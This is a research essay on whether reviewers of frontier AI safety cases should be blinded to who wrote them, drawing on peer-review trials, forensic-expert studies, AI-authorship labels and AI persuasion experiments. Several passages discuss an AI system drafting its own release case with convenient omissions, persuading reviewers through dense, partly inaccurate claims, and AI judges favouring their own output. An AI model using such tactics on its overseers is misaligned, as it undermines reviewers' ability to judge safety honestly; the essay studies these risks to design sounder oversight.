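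Hilda Bastian, who has researched peer review and held editorial roles at several journals, is less confident in this result. PLOS Blogs' *Unpacking the Biggest Trial Yet of Naming Authors in Peer Review* sets out Bastian's objections, most of which concern how the researchers reported the trial. All three researchers were editors of the journal that published the study, and they had no statistician. Bastian found no protocol or pre-registration, and the trial ran for three years instead of the planned two, with no explanation for the change. Functional Ecology's announcement, *Single vs double-blind peer review* (2019), lists several questions the researchers would examine "among other questions", which is much looser than an analysis plan.

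The most serious objection is that the trial's main analyses counted some rejections as successes. Editors could invite a revision, reject the paper but allow a new submission, or reject it outright, and the main analyses combined the first two. One of the findings about prestige was statistically significant for the combined outcome but not for invitations to revise. The trial also followed papers only until the editor's first decision, so it can't show which papers the journal eventually published or which were good.

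The result still has some value because the assignment was random, and Bastian checked the data and found that editors had not rejected more papers from one group than the other before review. Bastian thinks hiding names reduced bias at this journal but is unsure how much.

The same data show that double-blind review leaves editors' bias in place. *Editors are biased too* (Srivastava, Bernardino and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data and found that, among papers with high scores, editors were more likely to favour those whose first author was a man from a very rich country. The paper argues for triple-blind review on this basis. In safety review, whoever acts on the reviewer's report, such as a company's leadership, has the editor's role and will always know whose model it is.

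Earlier trials, mostly at medical journals, found much less. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce and colleagues, 2016) pooled three trials and found no clear effect of blinding on recommendations to reject. The estimate was so imprecise that blinding could have cut the odds of rejection by more than half or raised them by half. Three other trials showed no clear effect on review quality, although one of the older trials had found a small improvement, from 3.1 to 3.5 on a five-point scale (*The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review*, 1990).

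The effect of a name probably varies a lot between fields, and experiments with a Nobel laureate or other famous researchers show close to its maximum. Where researchers did find an effect, hiding names often took an advantage away from well-placed authors and gave little to anyone else. At a conference with a fixed number of places, that advantage still takes a place from someone else. A safety reviewer has no quota and approves any case that meets the standard, so removing the advantage would mean fewer approvals.

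### Agreement between reviewers

In 1982, Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci published a study in which they resubmitted twelve papers to the journals that had already published them, with invented authors at obscure institutions. As Tomkins and colleagues recount, the journals recognised three, and reviewers rejected eight of the other nine, often for serious flaws in method. Bias towards prestigious authors could explain this result, but so could chance. A journal that rejects 80 percent of submissions at random would reject at least eight out of nine about 44 percent of the time. Without a comparison group of papers resubmitted under their real authors' names, nobody can tell how much of the result was due to prestige and how much to chance.

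Peer review ratings contain a lot of noise. In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025) compared blinded and unblinded reviews of 530 submissions to a conference on judgment and decision making. Each submission got at least three reviews of each kind, according to INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025). Only 40 percent of the top-rated submissions under one system were also top-rated under the other.

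That figure overstates the effect of hiding names, because two sets of reviewers who both saw the names would also have disagreed about many papers. The two systems were about equally reliable. Pleskac told INFORMS that variability between reviewers was by far the strongest effect in the study.

Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, separates the effect of hiding authors' names from ordinary disagreement between reviewers. At a neuroscience conference, 245 reviewers scored 657 submissions, and each submission went to two reviewers who saw the names and two who didn't. The correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper was 0.26 with names and 0.23 without, so one reviewer's score accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other's. If the conference had used only the blind scores, it would have replaced 30 percent of the papers it would have accepted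 using only the scores given with names. Uchida estimates that about 25 of those 30 percentage points come from individual reviewers' reactions to individual papers, and the rest from hiding the names.

If the aim is consistency, adding reviewers is a better use of effort than hiding names. Tomkins and colleagues estimate that going from two blind reviewers to four would raise the reliability of a paper's average score from 0.50 to 0.63. UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025) reports that Pleskac's team recommends anonymous review combined with a lottery among the best submissions. A lottery might suit a conference with more good papers than places, but it would be a poor way to decide whether an AI system is safe.

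### Whether favouring the famous leads to mistakes

Reviewers who favour famous authors don't necessarily judge papers less accurately. Famous authors might write better papers, and a reviewer with limited time could reasonably use an author's name as a clue to a paper's quality.

Suppose reviewers assess 200 papers, half by famous authors and half by unknown ones, and can tell a good paper from a bad one 70 percent of the time. In one field, 60 of the famous authors' papers and 20 of the unknown authors' papers are good. In another field, each group has 40 good papers. A blind reviewer who accepts whatever looks good will make 60 mistakes in either field. Now suppose the reviewer sees the names and rejects every paper by an unknown author.

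| Field | Mistakes without names | Mistakes with names |
|---|---|---|
| Famous authors write better papers | 60 | 50 |
| Both groups write equally good papers | 60 | 70 |

In the first field, good papers by unknown authors are so rare that the reviewer has probably misjudged any that look good. Rejecting all papers by unknown authors is unfair to 20 people but reduces the total number of mistakes. In the second field, rejecting them all makes the decisions worse. An experiment that sends out one paper under two names would get the same result in both fields, because the reviewer responds to the names the same way in each. To tell the fields apart, someone has to find out later which papers were good.

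Uchida measured papers' later success by counting citations five years after the conference. Reviewers who could see authors' names scored students' papers about half a point lower than other papers on a ten-point scale, and hiding the names shrank that gap by more than 60 percent. But the students' papers were about as successful later on. They averaged 23 citations, compared with 28 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance, and they were slightly more likely to have been cited at least once.

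Scores from reviewers who had not seen the authors' names predicted citations just as well as scores from reviewers who had. In both cases, a paper that ranked ten percentiles higher on its score ranked about 2.6 percentiles higher on citations. Uchida's results rule out the possibility that choosing papers blind reduced citations by more than five per accepted paper. The average submission had about 26 citations, so a loss of up to a fifth is still possible.

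Citations are a poor measure of quality, partly because people cite famous authors whatever they write. This should have helped reviewers who knew the authors' names predict citations, but they did no better than reviewers who didn't know them.

The names did contain some information, since papers from the 20 top-ranked institutions later received 33 citations on average, compared with 20 for the rest. But blind reviewers also gave the top institutions' papers higher scores, so they could apparently get most of that information from the submission itself. In a second experiment, Uchida asked reviewers what they expected of each paper. Reviewers penalised students partly because they held wrong beliefs about the quality of the students' papers, but mostly because of other concerns, such as how engaging the talk would be. Neither the wrong beliefs nor the other concerns explained why reviewers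 favoured top institutions.

Pleskac and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at the judgment conference. Scores with and without names were about equally good at predicting which submissions became published papers, and neither predicted the quality of the talks. When reviewers could see the names, they favoured first authors who were PhD students, the opposite of what happened in neuroscience. Perhaps they were being kind to students, which is a reasonable goal for a conference but has little to do with the quality of the papers.

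This evidence comes from only two conferences, and whether an author's name is informative is a different question for reviewers of a safety case. Still, these experiments come closest to testing whether blinding makes reviews less accurate, and they found no sign that it does.

### How reviewers work out who wrote a paper

Blinding often fails. The studies below measured this in different ways, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

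| Setting | What the study measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Functional Ecology*, 2019 to 2022 | Reviewers who knew or suspected who the authors were | About 60%, and 90% of their guesses were at least partly right |
| The medical journal *BMJ*, 1998 | Reviewers who correctly identified the authors | 42% |
| A medical journal, 1990 | Reviewers for whom blinding failed | 27% |
| A heart and chest surgery journal, 2017 to 2024 | Papers for which at least one reviewer had an idea of the origin | 30%, and about 8% of those guesses were wrong |

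The *Functional Ecology* figures come from *Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias* (Fox, 2023), and the *BMJ* figure comes from Bastian. At the surgery journal, papers had two reviewers on average, so the chance that any one reviewer had an idea who had written a paper was probably closer to one in six. Uchida found that most guesses at the neuroscience conference were wrong, though guessing was optional.

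Heinemann, Boening and colleagues, in *Efficiency of Author Anonymization in Peer Review*, asked the surgery journal's reviewers how they knew who the authors were. The most common answer was that the journal had failed to remove identifying details, which a more careful editorial office could fix. The second was the references, since researchers tend to cite their own earlier work, and the third was familiarity with the research. Reviewers rarely mentioned writing style.

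Heinemann and colleagues also report that anonymous papers had a higher acceptance rate than identified ones, but their figures show the opposite. The journal accepted 42 percent of the papers whose origin a reviewer suspected (223 of 525) and 35 percent of the others (426 of 1,210). They seem to have compared each group's share of all accepted papers, which was larger for the anonymous group because it contained more papers. The higher rate for identified papers could reflect favouritism, or well-known groups may write better papers.

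In small fields, the subject of a paper can be enough to identify its author. For example, few people could have written a paper on one bird species on one island. Fox reports that reviewers recognised ecologists by where they worked, which organism they studied and what methods they used.

When authors post a preprint, a version of their paper put online before a journal has reviewed it, anyone can find their names by searching for the title. *Emerging trends in peer review* (Walker and Rocha da Silva, 2015) reports that the American Economic Association abandoned double-blind review partly because search engines had made this so easy. An editor's post at Oikos, *Where is double-blind review headed in the age of preprints?*, suggests that double-blind review "may no longer be a shield" now that preprints are common. But few of the ecology reviewers said they had seen a preprint or other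 named version, and Uchida found only 17 percent of the neuroscience submissions online during the review.

Software can identify authors too. Tomkins and colleagues report that in 2003 Shawndra Hill and Foster Provost used only a manuscript's citations to identify its authors, and were right 40 to 50 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 80 percent for authors with at least 100 earlier publications. Anonymity is therefore weakest for the people whose names have the most influence. Language models can also compare a manuscript's topic and style with everything an author has published, so current systems can presumably identify many more authors than the 2003 software could. A reviewer who asks a chatbot with web access to find related work might learn the authors' names by accident.

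Imperfect blinding can still help. In the ecology trial, hiding names changed the results even though about 54 percent of reviewers correctly identified at least some of the authors. If those reviewers behaved as though the journal had told them the names, the whole effect came from the other 46 percent, and perfect anonymity would have about doubled it.

Optional anonymity is less promising. Fox points out that authors from rich countries, who gain most from being known, are the least likely to hide their names. Reviewers could then treat anonymity as a sign that the author has no reputation to show, for the same reason they should treat a missing test result as bad news.

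A safety case for a frontier AI model would be harder to anonymise than almost any scientific paper. Only a few companies could have written it, and the details of its tests, monitoring systems and incident history would reveal which one. Removing those details would also remove much of the evidence. Questioning the developer's staff would reveal the company too, unless an intermediary passed questions and answers between the two sides, as journal editors do.

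## When the author's identity is evidence

Hiding the author of a frontier safety case would be difficult, and it might also make the review worse. The argument for doing it has three premises:

1. Knowing who wrote a safety case changes how a reviewer judges it.
2. The author's identity has no bearing on whether the system is safe.
3. Somebody can hide that identity from the reviewer.

The peer-review trials support the first premise, at least for famous names. But the second is doubtful, because a developer's identity can be good evidence about its claims.

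### What a track record is worth

Suppose two developers have each made 100 safety claims that someone later checked. 95 of the careful developer's claims held up, and 70 of the careless developer's did. A reviewer who knows the names should start out 95 percent confident in the careful developer's next claim and 70 percent confident in the careless one's. A reviewer who can't tell them apart should start at 82.5 percent for both, which underrates the careful developer's claim and overrates the careless one's.

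Now suppose the reviewer approves a claim at 90 percent confidence, and each developer submits a favourable test result. The table shows the reviewer's confidence if that result is three times, or 100 times, as likely when the claim is true as when it is false.

| Evidence | Careful developer | Careless developer | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track record only | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Result three times as likely if true | 98.3% | 87.5% | 93.4% |
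| Result 100 times as likely if true | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

The blind reviewer rejects both developers when there is no test result, although the careful one deserves approval. With the weaker result, the reviewer approves both, although one in eight of the careless developer's claims at that level is false. With the stronger result, the developer's name hardly matters. Names are therefore most useful when the evidence is weak, as it usually is in AI safety cases.

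Blinding also weakens developers' incentive to be careful. If the careless developer gets worse, so that only half its claims hold up, the blind reviewer's starting confidence in the careful developer drops to 72.5 percent.

In practice nobody has records this good. Suppose two developers had each made only 20 checked claims, and 19 held up for one and 14 for the other. A gap that large would appear about 9 percent of the time even if the developers were equally reliable. Some claims are also easier to get right than others, and a false claim that catastrophe is very unlikely can go uncontradicted for years. A reviewer who lacks a real record of a developer's claims may rely on the developer's fame instead, which is the bias that blinding was supposed to remove.

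Even if an intermediary passed on the record without the author's name, the record itself would probably reveal it. The model's prose in any transcript probably would too, because people who use the model every day may recognise it.

A reviewer who isn't told the developer's name will guess it, and a wrong guess can be worse than none, because the reviewer may then place the 95 percent confidence a careful developer would merit in a careless one.

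Removing Anthropic's name would also have prevented one of the best checks in the METR reviews. METR could compare the staff survey with the company's other documents only because it knew the survey was Anthropic's.

### Experts who don't know who is paying

A narrower form of blinding hides the client's identity from an expert but leaves the final reviewer fully informed. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score sex offenders on two standard risk scales. The experts thought this was real consulting work, and each met an actual attorney. They all got the same four files, but some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

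Prosecution experts gave higher risk scores than defence experts, by up to 0.85 standard deviations, according to Neal (2016) in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*. With a gap that size, a random prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a random defence expert about 73 percent of the time. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that in 29 percent of pairings on one scale, the two sides' scores differed by more than two standard errors in the direction that suited their clients. Ordinary variation would produce such a difference in fewer than 3 percent of pairings. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, not every expert showed the bias, and most people in the field try to be objective.

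In *Blind Expertise*, Robertson (2010) had already proposed a remedy in which a party to a lawsuit pays an intermediary to select a qualified expert, who gives an opinion without knowing which side asked. In *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution*, Robertson adds that the intermediary could choose at random from a screened list. Random choice matters because lawyers can usually predict what an expert will say. Among doctors who often testified about neurological birth injuries, only 21 percent came close to splitting their cases evenly between the two sides.

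The law professor Jonah Gelbach worries about "expert mining", in which a party consults many experts and presents only the most favourable one, much like running twenty tests and reporting the one pass. Under Robertson's rule, a party may withhold an unfavourable blinded opinion, but if it uses a favourable one, it must disclose every other blinded opinion it obtained on that question. Gelbach objects that some parties would still consult another expert after an unfavourable opinion, if jurors considered favourable opinions more reliable than unfavourable ones. Robertson doubts that this would happen often, since few kinds of expert opinion have known error rates. Both agree that the jury would not be misled, because it would see all the blinded opinions.

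The rule still lets a party hide a single bad opinion and hire an ordinary expert instead. Robertson accepts this because the scheme is voluntary and has to appeal to litigants. A safety regulator that can demand documents could require every opinion.

Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, showed 275 mock jurors a staged malpractice trial. Without a blinded expert, 46 percent found negligence. Blinded experts roughly doubled or halved the odds of that finding, depending on which side they supported, which would move the figure to about 63 or 30 percent. The researchers had written negligent care into the case, so a blinded expert for the defence pushed jurors towards the wrong answer. The label "blinded" deserves this influence only if blinded experts are right more often, which the experiment didn't test.

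This is difficult to transfer to AI. Either side in a lawsuit might be asking, but an expert who receives a safety case will assume that the developer is paying. The scheme needs other plausible clients, such as a regulator or an insurer, who ask the same questions through the same intermediary often enough that the expert can't tell who the client is.

Hiding the client also doesn't stop people's views from affecting who joins the list of assessors. Neal surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Eighteen would take capital cases from the defence, or from the defence and the court, but not from the prosecution, and nobody had the opposite preference. Hiding the client would prevent these eighteen from choosing by side. But another 42 refused all capital cases, and they were more opposed to the death penalty on average than those who accepted work from anyone. Similarly,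 people who think nobody should be building frontier AI may refuse to assess it for any client.

A structured method may be no substitute for blinding. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 people with relevant training to assess the credibility of an abuse allegation. They told each participant who had hired them: the defence, a lawyer for the alleged victim or the court. Half of the participants filled in a matrix comparing each piece of evidence with several hypotheses.

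Which side hired the participants had no significant effect on their credibility ratings, but it did affect which evidence they called most compelling. The matrix made no detectable difference. The effect on their choice of evidence only just reached significance, and earlier experiments of this kind have produced conflicting evidence about whether it exists. Participants also received a briefing that argued their client's position, so its arguments may have swayed them more than any sense of loyalty. If so, an intermediary would have to withhold the developer's pitch as well as its name.

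### Grading one item at a time

Blinding is most practical for a single piece of evidence. Robertson describes research in which fingerprint examiners reached different conclusions about the same print depending on what they knew about the case. An examiner comparing two prints doesn't need to know that the suspect has confessed.

AI evaluations contain many tasks like that. Suppose the developer of Larch, the invented model from the earlier examples, has 200 transcripts in which testers asked for help with a biological weapon. An intermediary could mix them with transcripts from other models, including some that specialists already know contain dangerous advice. Graders would mark how much help each transcript gives, without knowing which model produced it or whether a high mark would support or undermine a safety case. If they gave low marks to half of the transcripts known to be dangerous,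 the reviewer would know not to trust their low marks for Larch.

The same precaution makes sense when the grader is an AI system. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which AI judges scored a text higher when told that Claude had written it and lower when told that Gemini had, regardless of who actually wrote it. They also cite evidence that models favour their own output. Removing the author's name doesn't prevent this if the model recognises its own style.

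Graders who don't know which claim an item is meant to support can't judge whether it does. The most common fallacy Greenwell and colleagues found in the aircraft spacing case was evidence that didn't support its claim, so someone who knows the whole argument still has to check each item against its claim.

### Labels on AI-written text

A developer's name only partly identifies who wrote a text, because an AI system may have written much of it. Most experiments find that disclosing AI authorship makes little difference to how persuasive a text is. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies. The message was either unlabelled or labelled as the work of an expert AI model or a human policy expert. Messages moved support by almost 10 points out of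 100 on average, and the labels had no significant effect, although most people believed them. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, however, describes research on corrections of health misinformation in which an "AI-written" label did reduce persuasion, though strong arguments partly made up for it.

A label is useful in a safety review if it helps reviewers notice bad reasoning, so persuasion isn't quite the right measure. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. It asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy, and changed only the stated author.

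| Stated author | Average rating of fallacious comments, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| Not stated | 2.40 |

People rated sound comments about the same whatever the label. They were no better at spotting fallacies in comments labelled as AI-written than in unlabelled ones, but they were much worse, and spent less time on the task, with comments labelled as human-written. They did just as badly with the label "human with AI assistance", which most developers would choose for a safety case. The participants were members of the public reading short comments, so professional reviewers may do better.

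The three language models that Nahar and colleagues tested gave similar ratings whatever the label, but AI reviewers do react to some disclosures. Leysen and colleagues took 150 papers submitted to a machine learning conference and changed only the statement of how the authors had used AI. None of the six AI reviewers significantly penalised AI help with writing, code or research. All six lowered their ratings, by 0.2 to 4.1 points on a ten-point scale, when the statement said AI had done everything. Three also lowered their ratings when it said an AI agent had planned and run the experiments under human review.

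A penalty like that gives authors a reason to understate what the AI did, and so does the reaction of human readers. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, in which people trusted others less for admitting that they had used AI. Getting caught seems to be worse, according to another University of Arizona article, but that deters only people who expect to be caught.

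### Detecting AI-written safety cases

Software might be able to tell whether a person or an AI model wrote a safety case. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, trained neural networks to distinguish human-written assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases, from ones written by GPT-4o. They represented each case as a graph, with claims and evidence as points and the connections between them as lines. The best networks were right about 97 percent of the time.

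This is less impressive than it sounds. AI had written 61 of the 72 test cases, so a program that always answered "AI" would have scored 85 percent. The other 11 cases, written by humans, are too few to estimate the rate of false accusations reliably.

The networks may also have learned quirks of the data instead of signs of authorship. Of the 46 human-written cases in the whole collection, 39 came from one drone dataset with its own tree format, and none of the AI-written cases did, so a network could score well by recognising drones. The original AI-written cases also had no recorded connections, so Ikhwantri and Marijan had GPT-4o add them with a separate prompt. They acknowledge that the networks might be detecting traces of that step, but their analysis suggests that the networks relied more on the text than on the connections.

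Even a perfect detector of this kind would be little help to reviewers if every safety case involved AI. Leysen and colleagues read 160 statements of AI use from the conference, and none reported using no AI. Safety cases from AI companies are unlikely to be different.

### Whether to tell the reviewer

The argument for concealing the author's identity is that a bad inference is equally bad whoever wrote it. Leysen and colleagues recommend that conferences consider requiring the statement but not showing it to the AI reviewer, because doubts about AI-run experiments should lead to checks of the code and data, not to a lower score.

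One reason to disclose who wrote a report is accountability. If METR asks why the report describes a survey in a certain way, somebody at the company has to be able to explain. An employee who approved a model's draft without much thought may not be able to, and the reviewer should find that out early.

Disclosing which sections AI drafted can also help reviewers decide what to check. Suppose AI drafted 50 sections of a safety case and people drafted another 50, and that 10 percent of the AI sections and 2 percent of the human ones contain an invented or unsupported fact. A reviewer with time to check 50 sections would find five of the six flawed ones by checking all the AI drafts, and about three by choosing at random. These rates are made up, and as models improve, AI drafts could become more reliable than human ones, in which case a reviewer relying on an old impression of AI writing would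 check the wrong sections.

Which model wrote the text matters even more. The reviewer has more reason to look for convenient omissions if the system under review drafted the case for its own release than if an unrelated model did.

A review can hide the author's identity at first and reveal it later. A reviewer could judge the reasoning, write down the verdict, and then learn who drafted each part before deciding which facts to check. This takes little extra effort, and it would work for AI reviewers too.

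The statement should also include what the developer asked the model to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot shifted their views by 12.6 points out of 100 with no label and 13.1 with a prominent AI label. The label made little difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

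Explicit warnings don't always work this well. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot tended to flatter them lowered their trust in it but had limited effect on whether its advice swayed them. Safety reviewers already know that a safety case is written to argue for approval, so they would learn less from seeing the instructions than the British participants did. But "make the strongest case for release" and "list every reason this case might fail" would produce very different drafts, and the finished text may not reveal which instruction the developer gave. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out, disclosure of the instructions depends on what the deployer chooses to report, so checking it would require access to the logs.

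## AI persuasion in writing and in conversation

A rule that allows only written submissions, with no replies, would let an AI system draft a safety case but not discuss it with the reviewer. Researchers have measured how much less persuasive AI models are when they can't hold a conversation, mostly by having them argue about politics with members of the public.

### What a fixed text keeps

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, December 2025) is by far the largest of these studies. It covered 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the position again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

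Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model, and could not reply. Conversation moved opinions 41 percent more than the message for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 52 percent more for its GPT-4.5. The message therefore had 71 percent of the effect of a conversation for GPT-4o (1/1.41) and 66 percent for GPT-4.5 (1/1.52). The published figures for GPT-4o are slightly inconsistent, because if the message moved opinions 6.1 points and conversation moved them 2.94 points more, the gain would be 48 percent. The message would then have had 67 percent of the effect of a conversation, which is still about two-thirds.

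Even that probably overstates what interaction adds. A model that replies seven times usually writes far more than 200 words, so the people in conversations also had more to read. A 200-page safety case would not have that disadvantage in length.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for conversation. They recruited 3,681 Americans in May 2024 and had GPT-4 argue against their views on immigration or on teachers' politics in the classroom. Participants read one generic message, read one tailored to their background, or had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4. In the conversations, GPT-4 either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws reasons for change out of the person. Most versions moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points. Direct argument in conversation did about as well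 as the generic message, and motivational interviewing was often the weakest.

Differences between the two studies could explain their different results. Argyle and colleagues kept their conversations to a few minutes at most, and checked that GPT-4 made much the same core arguments in every version, so talking to it may have added little new material. They also chose two issues on which Americans are deeply divided. The results may not conflict, though, because if a message moves people 3 points, a 41 percent gain is only 1.2 points, and Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences only above about 1.5.

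Newer models produce similar results. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to talk Americans out of conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they believed and why they believed it, and GPT-5.2 replied to their reasons. A conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points out of 100, a single tailored message by 11.8, and a chat about an unrelated topic by 1.4.

A fixed text can also be much less persuasive than a conversation. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with a language model about the conspiracy theories lowered belief in them by 7.0 and 7.5 points. Most of that advantage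 remained when the conversation was compared with a static list of the known facts.

| Experiment | Fixed text | Share of the conversation's effect that the text kept |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o | 200-word persuasive message | 71% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4.5 | 200-word persuasive message | 66% |
| Argyle and colleagues, GPT-4 | One generic persuasive message | No clear loss |
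| Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | One message tailored to the reader's reasons | 79% (plausibly 58 to 101%) |
| Costello and colleagues, Trump | Same list of facts for everyone | About 19% |
| Costello and colleagues, Kirk | Same list of facts for everyone | About 13% |

The lists contained only information, so they lacked argument and tailoring to a particular reader's doubts as well as interaction. A safety case is more like the tailored message, because the developer usually knows who will review it. METR publishes its objections, so a model could answer them in the next draft before METR raises them again.

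A shopping experiment also suggests that the chat format matters less than how the model uses it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 22 percent of people chose a sponsored product from a search page that favoured such products. The figure was about 27 percent when a chatbot only ranked them higher, and 61 percent when the chatbot actively promoted them. The search page contained no sales pitch, so we can't tell how well a written one would have worked.

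### Dense claims and lost accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied how the models argued. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values moved people less than either group. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average.

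The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation was the best predictor of persuasion. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation between the versions tested.

Accuracy fell as models made more claims. Overall, 81 percent of the 466,769 claims checked were accurate, but the most persuasive models were less accurate when told to use information. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o went from fewer than 10 claims per conversation to more than 25, while the accurate share fell from 78 to 62 percent. Its false claims therefore rose from about two per conversation to nine or more. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another.

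Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated what someone could achieve by combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions.

| | Average version | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They look more like a by-product of making so many claims. An AI system that drafts a safety case could therefore probably drop its false claims without becoming much less convincing. But its accurate claims could "still mislead by omission", as an AIhub article about this research points out.

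Facts clearly matter, but more of them may not always help. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand told GPT-4 to argue against conspiracy theories without evidence or reasoning, the drop in belief shrank from 10.9 points to 3.8. Telling it to be brief halved the number of words and removed a third of the claims, yet belief fell by 13.8 points. The comparison could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the effect, so brevity may still have weakened the effect. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tested seven newer models, also got different results from instructions to use information, perhaps because the models and the wording of the instructions differed.

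### Limiting length and speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of a cap on an AI advocate. It compared AI models with human persuaders, including professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did. After the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, it led by 4.1 points.

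The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

But the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion, and it kept about 70 percent of its full effect. The cap was also severe, cutting the AI's side of a conversation from about 1,900 words to 350. GPT-4's persuasiveness against conspiracy theories did not detectably fall when it went from about 1,200 words to 600. A modest page limit on a safety case would therefore probably do little to limit persuasion. A cap this severe might work, but it would also remove evidence the reviewer needs. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so the drop can't be attributed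 to length alone, and a reply's speed hardly matters to someone reading a finished document.

Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had "lied or made things up" had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

### AI voices

All of those conversations were in text, and much less is known about AI systems that speak. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), language models persuaded people in both text and audio. Only 24 people were in the audio group, and they could read a transcript as they listened, so the result is little help in comparing the two. In a much larger experiment, described in *The sound of persuasion*, 4,300 people had phone conversations with AI agents. The researchers randomly gave the agents male or female voices, which allows a comparison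 between voices but not between speech and text.

Nobody seems to have compared the same AI argument in speech and in writing on a large scale. Human speakers gain little from video when they try to change attitudes, but AI could be different because its advantage seems to come from how much it says. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say. A voice might make an AI system seem warmer or more confident, but it would also slow it down. A written-only rule takes away a gifted speaker's best medium, but it may still let an AI system use the medium in which it is most persuasive.

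### From survey volunteers to safety reviewers

The people in these experiments were mostly paid survey participants who spent a few minutes on a question they had no duty to get right. A safety reviewer may have months to decide, access to data, and colleagues who disagree. Political opinions also depend partly on values, but whether a filter blocks 99 percent of harmful requests is a factual question.

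An AI's persuasive effect on a reviewer probably fades with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But those participants had no reason to revisit the argument, while a reviewer will probably reread the safety case just before deciding.

It is also unclear how a shift on an opinion scale translates into a decision. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) warns that comparisons between conversation and static messages may not carry over well to behaviour. AI can affect behaviour, though. In the contest with fundraisers, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while talking to the professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

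Written safety cases can also contain too many claims to check. Suppose a safety case makes 1,000 factual claims, 20 of them false, and the reviewer has time to check 50 at random. The reviewer will find one false claim on average, and has about a 35 percent chance of finding none. If the developer made the same case in 200 claims with the same error rate, the reviewer would still find one on average, but three would remain instead of 19. Knowing which claims the conclusion depends on would help more than a shorter case, which is a good reason to ask for Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) or Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), since both show how claims support the conclusion.

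Reviewers can take their time checking the claims in a written document, which is harder to do in conversation. The AI in the 2026 experiments made more than two checkable claims a minute, and stopping to look one up would have held up the conversation.

None of these experiments tested whether experts can be persuaded about their own field. The debaters and fundraisers were experts at persuading, but they were not the ones being persuaded. The closest evidence is that the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. The difference is modest, and even the better-informed participants were members of the public.

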